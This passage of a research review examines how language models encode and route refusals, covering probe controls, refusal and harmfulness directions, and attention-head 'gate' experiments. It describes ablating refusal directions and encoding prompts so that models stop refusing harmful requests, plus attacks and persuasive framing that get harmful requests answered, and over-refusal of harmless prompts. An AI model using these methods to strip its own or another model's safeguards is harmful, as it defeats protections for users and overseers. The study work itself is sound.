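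Sceptics question studies such as *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states at the tokens of an answer and found information about whether the answer was true. The researchers themselves reported that the classifiers generalise only between tasks that call for similar skills.

### Why a probe can separate anything

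Frank's probes for political sensitivity classified all 48 training prompts correctly at every layer tested in all nine models. Frank then trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B to tell food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with eight prompts on each subject. These probes also scored 100% at all 12 layers, but that does not justify concluding that Qwen3-8B has a dedicated food detector. Frank also shuffled the political labels 200 times, so that they no longer depended on the prompts' content. The probes still reached 100% from the third layer onward.

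A linear probe can usually fit any labelling of a small set of prompts because hidden states have so many dimensions. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three red and blue points however they are coloured, as long as they are not all in a line. No straight line can separate the four corners of a square if one pair of opposite corners is red and the other is blue. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in d dimensions a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points under any labelling, barring special arrangements. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the limit is 4,097 prompts, far more than 48.

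The same result follows from the algebra of the probe. Let the hidden states of the 48 prompts form the rows of a matrix A. If no row is a combination of the others, then for any list of labels y the weights

w = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

give Aw = y, which means that the probe reproduces every label exactly. The penalty λ shrinks the predictions slightly, but they keep the right sign as long as the prompts differ by much more than the penalty can smooth over. A perfect score on the training prompts therefore reflects the number of prompts and dimensions, whatever the model has learned.

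### Leaving out a whole category

Using unseen prompts makes the test informative again, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on them. When Frank tested the shuffled-label probes on held-out prompts, their accuracy fell to about 50%. Probes trained on the true labels scored between 73 and 100%, depending on the model.

This check can still be too easy. If one Tiananmen prompt is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can succeed just by detecting the word "Tiananmen". Frank therefore held out each of the six subjects in turn. Average accuracy was still well above chance, ranging from 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 100% for three other models.

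The scores are slightly inflated because Frank reports the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged across a band of layers defined in advance, GLM-4's score drops from 94.8 to 78.8%, and Phi-4-mini's from 99.0 to 83.3%. The other six models lose less than six percentage points. The test groups are also so small that a single misclassified prompt about Xinjiang would give Qwen3-8B its score of 97.9%.

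The result also depends on the control prompts. Frank's control prompts are about subjects unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe that only recognised China might also pass the held-out test. Adding control prompts about uncontroversial Chinese subjects would test whether the probe detects more than that.

### What the question gives away

Many studies train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Kazei points out that this is easy when a test set mixes simple questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, as test sets often do. The model will probably get a question that mentions 2025 wrong, and any text classifier can spot the year.

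Kazei's benchmark has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. To break the link between dates and errors, it includes 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei compared each probe with four prompt-only baselines, which are classifiers that see features of the question, such as its words, length, year and subject, but no hidden states. The quantity of interest is

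gain = accuracy of the hidden-state probe − accuracy of the best prompt-only baseline

In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and by 3.0 on questions about older facts, but fell 2.5 points behind on obscure ones. All three differences are within the noise. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

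Refusal was much easier to detect than correctness. The gain of 7.4 points for distinguishing coming refusals from coming wrong answers rose to 9.6 when Kazei used only questions about recent events, the only kind the model refused. Kazei convincingly explains the contrast by noting that the model computes its next word from its hidden state, so the state just before a refusal has to encode the refusal in some form. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not encode correctness at all.

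The refusal probe may detect something quite narrow. Kazei checked which tokens the probe's direction makes more likely, and the top ten were all versions of the word "as". Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe seems to detect the opening that the model is about to write rather than a general signal that the model lacks the answer.

The weak result for correctness does not hold for every model. On two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its advantage over majority guessing when Kazei moved it to a different question set without retraining, while the advantage vanished for Qwen and Gemma. Size does not explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the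 difference comes from Llama's post-training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer wrongly.

A classifier built on word counts may also miss features of a question that a language model would detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a stricter baseline, predicting a model's errors from a different model's hidden states. On standard evaluations, the model's own hidden states did no better. They suggest that models mostly get the same questions right, which could hide any private knowledge a model has about its own answers. A similar concern applies to the numbers that models refused to give in Shrivastava and Holtzman's study. If another model's hidden state for "surgeon" predicts the refused IQ figure equally well, the probe is picking up how text generally describes surgeons.

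### Closing the output channel

The text of a model's free-form answer contains clues about whether the answer is right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write logical conclusions and measured ten features of the visible text, including its length, format and completeness. They scored predictors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. With answers graded by keyword matching, the text features scored 0.870 and the hidden-state probes 0.856. With two AI judges as graders, the text features scored higher than the probes by a wider margin, at 0.947 against 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model under the strict standard. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text without a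 probe.

Closing the output channel means designing the task so that the reply contains no such clues. Villuri and colleagues gave the model a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its answers carried no information. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.964, even on logical structures left out of its training. This looks like a dramatic dissociation, but the model scores every token before it picks one, and the relevant quantity is

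m = score(YES) − score(NO)

The model answers YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose m is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both, but it has ranked them correctly.

Most of the supposedly hidden verdict was already in the output scores. The margin m scored 0.887 without any probe, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a threshold of zero gave the model an accuracy of 50%. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised that to 81%. The probe scored 0.076 higher than the margin, but only 0.010 and 0.008 higher in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

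The base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model already favoured YES before any post-training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the gap had little to do with withholding. A large gap between what a model encodes and what it states can arise even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

The logic task still had a weakness, because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. A probe given the conclusion without its premises scored 0.817. Villuri and colleagues removed this clue with a spatial task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge a proposed final position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the coordinates alone don't show whether the position is correct.

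| Length of path | Probe that sees only the proposed position | Margin between YES and NO | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The probe found almost nothing on the longer paths, where there was almost nothing to find. On the shorter paths, it beat the margin by about 0.12, more than it had on the logic task. A real gap therefore remained with the obvious clues removed, though the probe was far from accurate.

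The threshold problem doesn't affect every earlier result. Gekhman and colleagues' measure K depends only on how a method ranks the candidate answers, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If their gap of 40% is not real, something other than the threshold problem must explain it.

When a model openly refuses, its reply contains no answer to inspect. But the model still assigns probabilities to the possible answers as it starts to refuse. If the right answer is the most probable of these, the model does encode it, and an auditor could find it without examining the hidden states.

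### How much hidden states add

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from the answer, its format, the full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then added hidden states and measured the improvement in AUC for detecting errors. The two tasks were recalling the catalogue identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and answering multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

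| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Outputs and prompt | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Llama's gain on multiple choice fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full written reply. All the gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but reporting only the 0.944 for Qwen would have given a very different impression from reporting the 0.0016.

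The gains on recall are tiny partly because errors on that task are easy to predict. Li and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist in the catalogue, and the identifier alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen. A baseline of 0.989 leaves at most 0.011 to gain. Hidden states closed a similar share of the gap to a perfect score on both tasks, about 14% on recall and 16 to 17% on multiple choice, using the fuller baseline for Llama.

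A small gain also doesn't mean the hidden states lack the information. The model computes its output from those states, so the information in the two should overlap. An auditor can use the gain to judge whether looking inside the model is worth the trouble, which is a separate question from whether the model encodes the answer.

Hidden states look more useful when the baseline is weaker. When Li and colleagues left token probabilities and agreement between samples out of the baseline, the gain from hidden states grew for both models. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler baseline, which ranked answers by the probability of their text. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then ranked new answers along the resulting direction. This beat the baseline by up to 32 points on two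 factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They concluded that the five models they tested contained more information about correctness than their outputs reflected.

But the probability of an answer's text is a weak baseline. Gemma 2 2B scored 44.4% with it on one of the factual benchmarks, and unlike the direction, this method had no labelled examples to learn from. It is also the main comparison that Armstrong and colleagues make throughout, so the size of the gap is little evidence of how the direction would compare with a combined baseline like the one Li and colleagues built.

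The especially large gains on TruthfulQA could reflect a real dissociation. A popular misconception is likely text, so a model might favour it in its output while encoding that it is false. The gains could also arise because the direction fitted to the 50 examples captures how this benchmark words its true answers. Some evidence supports this second explanation. In two models, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for the factual benchmarks, and a direction learned from factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA.

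### When the prompt names the forbidden concept

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They chose 17 concepts and gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of each task, such as describing an arctic environment. One version gave only the task. For the arctic task, the other four added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

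The model obeyed both bans on the bear and never used the forbidden words in its replies. But probes detected the forbidden concept much more strongly under the ban than in the plain task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference reached 0.632 when the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and 0.810 when they used only the tokens associated with the concept.

The two differences may simply come from the words "white bear" in the prompt. They peaked at layers 1 and 4, where a hidden state still largely reflects the word at its own position. At the last token, where one would look for an influence on the reply, the peak was only 0.278 and the effect faded in deeper layers.

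The ban that describes the bear without naming it is a better test. The difference for that ban reached 0.529, in the final layer, so matching words cannot be the whole explanation. However, any competent reader would still work out from the description in the prompt which animal it means. None of the five versions includes the description without the ban, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of bringing it up.

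The results suggest that probe scores rose mostly because the prompt mentioned the concept. Scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and lowest when it left the concept out. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that this falls short of the human effect and that their evidence is correlational. They also found a small difference in behaviour. Replies under the ban were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain task were, by 0.012 on their similarity measure.

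Prompts about censored history also name their topic, as a question about Tiananmen does. This is harmless in a study of request encoding, where the probe is supposed to detect what the question is about. But it is a mistake to present the result as evidence that the model is holding back an answer.

### What survives the objections

Some results pass these tests. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used hidden states to estimate statistics such as county unemployment and company assets more accurately than the models' written answers did. The regression had labelled examples and the written answers did not, but the paper also reports estimates that beat the written answers without any labelled data on the statistic being estimated, by transferring what the method had learned from other statistics. That is a demanding held-out test, although written answers are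 a weaker baseline than token probabilities.

Villuri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a model that answers well. It got 82 of the logic items wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures recovered the correct verdict on 63% of them. Guessing would give about half, so the probe's advantage is modest.

Another objection is that the model may never use the information a probe finds. Causal interventions can test this, and Kazei's two directions in Qwen3-1.7B gave different results. Pushing the hidden state towards refusal on questions the model had answered wrongly made 97% of replies open with refusal wording, though only 30% became full refusals. Random directions of the same size had no comparable effect. Pushing along the correctness direction changed few answers, and the effect was about as large whichever way the state was pushed. In this model, the refusal direction influences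 behaviour, but there is no good evidence that the correctness direction does.

Baselines made up of questions the model has never encountered, such as Dingeto's, expose probes that rely on surface clues, but they don't catch every problem. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and that some false answers look much like true ones inside the model. A probe could then mistake a familiar false association for a fact, and such a baseline would not reveal the error.

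### A checklist of controls

1. Shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on unseen examples. Accuracy should fall to chance.
2. Hold out whole categories, and choose the layer before looking at the test results.
3. Train one classifier on the text of the prompt and another on a different model's hidden states. The probe should beat both.
4. Compare the probe with the best available output measure, including token probabilities, and give that measure the same labelled examples.
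5. Test the probe on questions whose answers the model never learned, and on popular falsehoods.
6. If the prompt forbids something, include a version that mentions it in the same words without forbidding it.
7. Steer along the probe's direction in a setting where the model does answer, and compare the effect with random directions of the same size.

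## First explanation: a learned mechanism turns recognition into refusal

According to the first explanation, a refusal takes two steps. The model first recognises something about the request, such as its harmfulness or political sensitivity, and then a separate mechanism, learned in post-training, selects a refusal. In a model with different post-training, the same recognition may lead to an answer instead. On this view, post-training changes what the model does with the facts it encodes but does not remove them.

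Frank divides the process into detection, routing and output. Detection means that a linear probe can read a property of the request from the hidden states, even on held-out categories. Routing is the learned process that maps the detected property to a kind of response, such as a direct answer, a refusal or a slanted account, and output is the response itself. Frank infers routing indirectly, from interventions that change the response but leave detection intact.

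This explanation concerns request encoding. Frank's ablation experiments suggest that at least three of the four models tested also have the facts, but the experiments do not show whether a model retrieves the answer before it refuses.

### From one refusal direction to several

The idea of a separate refusal mechanism draws heavily on work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

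Removing the direction barely changed the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the removal and 79.8% after it. If refusal and factual recall depended on the same components, removing the model's ability to refuse should have damaged its recall too. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B, perhaps because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

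The experiment could not establish what the direction represents, because the harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous. The intervention may have made the model classify yoga as dangerous, or it may only have made the model start a refusal, and the warning followed because refusals usually include one.

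Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on replies to harmless prompts. They found whole cones of them. If b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

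r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at or above zero and at least one above it

and every r in the cone controls refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions.

Even when two directions are at right angles, ablating one may change how far the hidden states lie along the other in later layers, which mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on either does not affect the other across the layers. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test. That rules out a single switch for refusal, but a model could still have a separate routing step with several paths through it.

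Models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, in much the same way. The style of refusal varied, with some directions producing appeals to policy and others producing requests for clarification.

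Refusal rates were near their maximum at the steering strengths Joad and colleagues report, which could hide differences between the directions. Ablation distinguished the directions better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. Declining a forbidden request therefore depends on partly different components from declining one the model cannot fulfil, and a hidden state far along a "refusal direction" does not by itself show that the model is holding something back.

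### Where harmfulness and refusal separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined two positions in the prompt to separate the two properties that the 2024 comparison had mixed together.

Before a chat model receives the user's instruction, software wraps it in a template that adds a few special tokens after the instruction to mark where it ends. Zhao and colleagues took one hidden state at the last token of the instruction and another at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens. Both positions can draw on the entire instruction through attention, but the model starts its reply at the second.

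Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so those cases cannot show whether hidden states group by harmfulness or by behaviour. The informative cases are the model's mistakes. The researchers sorted instructions into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. They used the first two groups to define two clusters, and then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. One of their measures, for a hidden state h, was

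s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A high score places the instruction with the refused harmful ones.

| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

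The hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, whatever the model went on to do, and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction tracked harmfulness in both kinds of mistake in every model.

This looks like recognition followed by routing, but the second column could also mean that the model accepts some harmful instructions because it misjudges them as harmless. The hidden states at the end of the prompt would then still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises this objection and acknowledges that the clusters alone do not rule it out.

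The first column has a weakness too, because a hidden state strongly reflects the token at its own position, and instructions can end in a full stop, a question mark or a word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the instruction's last token explained where prompts fell along a harm direction computed at the position used in the first column. If a collection of harmful instructions is punctuated differently from a collection of harmless ones, punctuation alone could make accepted harmful instructions cluster with refused ones.

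Punctuation probably doesn't fully explain the clusters. After the researchers corrected for the last token, prompts still had similar positions along the harm direction in models trained on the same recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74 across the 21 recipes compared. But the clusters are weaker evidence than they first appear, and the case for two separate properties depends mostly on interventions.

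### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity of about 0.1). But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish them by counting refusals. They needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects on the reply.

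Models normally give a negative reply to requests they judge harmful. The reply inversion task reverses this link. The model reads a description of a request and must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No", a word typical of refusals, if it could not.

The researchers' slides give two examples:

| Request | Reply without steering | Reply after steering along the harmfulness direction | Reply after adding the refusal direction |
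|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Without steering, the model answers "No" when asked whether making a cake could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", so the model now treats the cake as harmful. Adding the refusal direction instead generally leaves the answer at "No", which suggests that this direction doesn't make requests seem more harmful.

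The bomb request is the more revealing case. The unsteered model correctly answers that the request could cause harm, and a direction that increased apparent harm would not change that answer. Adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal, whereas the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request. If the same is true of Gemma 7B, its warning about yoga was more likely a justification added to a refusal than the result of a changed assessment of yoga.

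A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model that answers "No" to this question has answered it, not refused. The researchers agreed that their "refusal rate" in this task was just the rate of "No" answers. They said the "refusal direction" was named for what it does, and suggested that it works by eliciting refusal tokens, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that without the two prescribed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes reply with something like "No".

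Given this objection, the task shows only that making a request look harmful to the model and making the model produce refusal words are different interventions. It doesn't show that the model has any general representation of declining. Kazei's refusal probe doesn't show this either, since it mostly picked up the opening word "As". For some models, routing may be little more than choosing the first few words.

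### Many kinds of harm, one kind of refusal

If recognition and response are separate, many kinds of recognition could lead to the same response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports this pattern, with harmfulness directions varying more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, but most of the differences they describe are between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal.

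Zhao and colleagues used the separation to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls into, regardless of whether the model refuses. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that persuasive framing had led Qwen2 to answer, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained for moderation. Qwen2 had therefore encoded the harmfulness of many requests that it still answered. Latent Guard was also good at detecting over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request that its hidden states place among the harmless ones.

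Some of this recognition seems to develop before a model learns to refuse. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* examines versions of the open model OLMo saved at different points in training. Steering the finished model with harmfulness directions from late in the first stage of training had a modest effect, while directions from any point in post-training worked much better. These exploratory results fit the idea that post-training attaches a response to existing recognition, but post-training may also have changed the recognition itself.

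*HARC* (2026) presents a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse. It also reports that attacks suppress these directions before the model begins its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks left the harmfulness signal largely intact, so attacks probably differ in how much they weaken recognition.

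### Similar recognition, different replies

Frank begins the argument for routing by comparing models. If recognising a sensitive subject determined the reply, models that recognise it equally well should reply alike. Frank had people classify 128 replies that four models gave, in Chinese, to questions about subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. A reply could belong to more than one category.

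| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out subjects | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

The models' replies differ far more than their probe scores. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini have the same score, but one mostly repeated the party's account and the other mostly evaded the question. A second person reclassified all the replies and agreed completely on refusals and substantially on propaganda, but only fairly well on evasion.

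Each model's 32 replies cover only 16 questions, because half the replies come from a control condition in which Frank ablated an unrelated direction. The probe scores come from a different set of prompts than the replies. Neither limitation is likely to explain a difference as large as 94% versus 0% for propaganda.

The table is good evidence that recognising a sensitive subject does not determine the reply, but weak evidence about how recognition turns into refusal. The models come from different companies and differ in their training text as well as their post-training. DeepSeek's wrong facts could reflect gaps in its knowledge, a possibility that Pan and Xu had great trouble ruling out in their study. Only GLM-4 refused at all, in about one reply in eight.

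Within one family of models, replies changed between generations. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of the 16 Chinese questions. Two later models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, refused none, and an AI judge gave their answers the maximum score for following the party's account. Frank interprets this as the same recognition leading to a new response. However, AI judges tend to see political slant too readily. In a separate check, a human agreed with the judge on only 14 of the 43 replies it had classified as politically evasive.

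Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is Frank's example of detection without routing. Probes detected political content in its hidden states, but it refused none of the sensitive questions in English and only 6.2% (one in 16) in Chinese. Frank concludes that post-training never taught this model to act on what it detects.

Yi suggests that a model can distinguish sensitive questions from ordinary ones and still answer them, but the evidence is weak. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, and it does not appear in the table of held-out probe scores. Without that test, a high score could mean very little, as Frank showed with shuffled labels. A low refusal rate also doesn't rule out slanted answers, which the newer Qwen models gave without refusing anything.

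### Gates and amplifiers

So far, routing is only a name for whatever happens between detection and output. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tried to identify the components responsible, focusing on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

Frank proposes that a few heads form a chain. A gate is a head partway through the model whose state influences whether the chain starts, and amplifiers are later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate attends to the sensitive word in a political question, but to punctuation in a matched control question. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position, which suggests that they respond to what the gate writes into the hidden states rather than to the question.

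Measuring how strongly each head directly pushes the output towards refusal does not reveal the gate. In Qwen3-8B, the gate ranked 292nd on this measure and contributed less than 1% of the direct push. If Frank is right, the gate matters because of what it triggers in later heads, so finding it requires an intervention.

Frank's main intervention swaps the activity of one head between a sensitive prompt and its matched control. First, the model writes a short reply to the control prompt. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability of that reply's tokens, so that a higher ℓ means a less likely reply. The reply is less likely after the sensitive prompt, and the difference is the gap:

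G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

Two tests then measure how much of the gap one head accounts for:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's activity from control)] ÷ G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's activity from sensitive) − ℓ(control)] ÷ G

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as if the prompt were harmless. Sufficiency is the share of the gap that appears when only this head behaves as if the prompt were sensitive. A gate should score above zero on both. An amplifier should show some necessity but little sufficiency.

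A third test, knockout, sets the gate's contribution to zero and checks whether later heads then push less towards refusal. Frank ran all three tests on 120 pairs of prompts in each of three models.

| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads that weakened after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

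These effects are small. If the gap in Qwen3-8B were 2.0, swapping the gate's activity would close only about 0.023 of it. But the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, and none of the results matched the real one.

Knockout provides better evidence of a chain, with some complications. In an exploratory check on 20 pairs, removing Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. One random head reached 7.7%, so the gate stands out, but not by a wide margin. In each of the three models, one later head also contributed more to refusal after the knockout. In Phi-4-mini, that head was the one Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, which is hard to reconcile with a simple chain from gate to amplifiers.

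Part of the gap must also come from the change of subject, because a reply to the control prompt would be less likely after a question on a different subject even if the model refused neither. A head that carries the subject forward could therefore score on both tests without playing any part in refusal. This is a particular concern for Qwen3-8B, which refused only 9 of 120 political prompts. Eight of those refusals were about Tiananmen. The knockout test is less affected because it measures a push towards refusal words.

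### One head or many

Changing a number inside the model may not change its reply, so Frank also tested behaviour. Phi-4-mini responded to harmful requests under six conditions, and raters who did not know the condition classified 33 replies from each as refusals or non-refusals. The two main raters agreed on 194 of the 198 replies.

| Heads that Frank intervened on | Replies that were refusals |
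|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Intervening on the gate alone made almost no difference, though with only 33 replies, the true effect could be anything from a 15-point fall in refusals to no fall at all. Intervening on ten heads across several layers cut refusals by 76 percentage points. Refusal in Phi-4-mini therefore seems to depend on a group of heads spread through the model, and the rest can still produce refusals when one is lost, even if that one is the supposed trigger.

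Intervening on ten heads had a larger effect than intervening on 26, which suggests that the choice of heads matters more than their number. But none of the six conditions used ten random heads from several layers, so the experiment can't rule out that any intervention that broad would disrupt refusals. The result also didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, even though knockout had shown that later heads depended on the gate.

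Attention heads are only part of the process. The small networks in each layer contributed about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on a varied set of prompts, and about 61% on prompts about a single subject. Frank has not yet worked out what those networks compute.

### Objections and Frank's replies

One objection is that routing is only a label for the effects of interventions. If changing the hidden states changes the reply, something between them must have mattered, but it need not be a distinct learned step. Frank largely accepts this. In the first study, Frank describes routing as a functional abstraction and not a physical module, concedes that other internal arrangements could produce the same data, and asks for circuit-level evidence. The study of gates and amplifiers, a response to that request, identifies parts of a path from recognition to refusal. It does not show that post-training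 created the path, because none of the reported circuit tests compares a model with its own base version.

Another objection is that each model seems to have its own mechanism. The gates sit at different depths, and in one of the tests the gate was the head with the strongest effect in two of the three models, but not in Qwen3-8B. Frank replies that the claim is that a trigger is followed by distributed amplification, not that particular heads sit in particular places. Nine other models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, had candidate heads with necessity scores of 1.0 to 4.7%. Frank did not run the knockout test on these models and does not claim that they share the full mechanism.

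Frank also tested whthe political direction from Qwen3-8B would transfer to GLM-4. It had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4's own political direction and did not noticeably reduce GLM-4's refusals. Frank takes this as evidence that the two models learned independent representations. But models trained separately have no reason to use the same coordinates for the same property, so the directions would probably not match even if both models worked the same way.

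The strongest objection is that "gate" is the wrong word for a head like the one in Phi-4-mini, which accounts for about 3% of the gap and whose removal leaves 32 of 33 refusals in place. Frank answers that the gate triggers a process that other heads sustain, and that it neither contains the policy nor determines the reply alone. That answer is consistent with the data, but it makes the claim much weaker than the word "gate" suggests, since very little gets through a real gate when it is shut.

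The best support for a trigger comes from an experiment in which Frank encoded the prompts, leaving little of the usual recognition signal at the gate's layer. Phi-4-mini then refused none of 120 harmful requests. When Frank restored the gate's activity from the plain version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals. Nobody verified that count by hand, but the effect is far larger than any from removing the gate. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the gate or groups of up to ten heads produced no refusals, but that model had refused only 9 of its 120 prompts in plain form, so there was little refusal to restore.

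## Second explanation: refusal follows wording and framing

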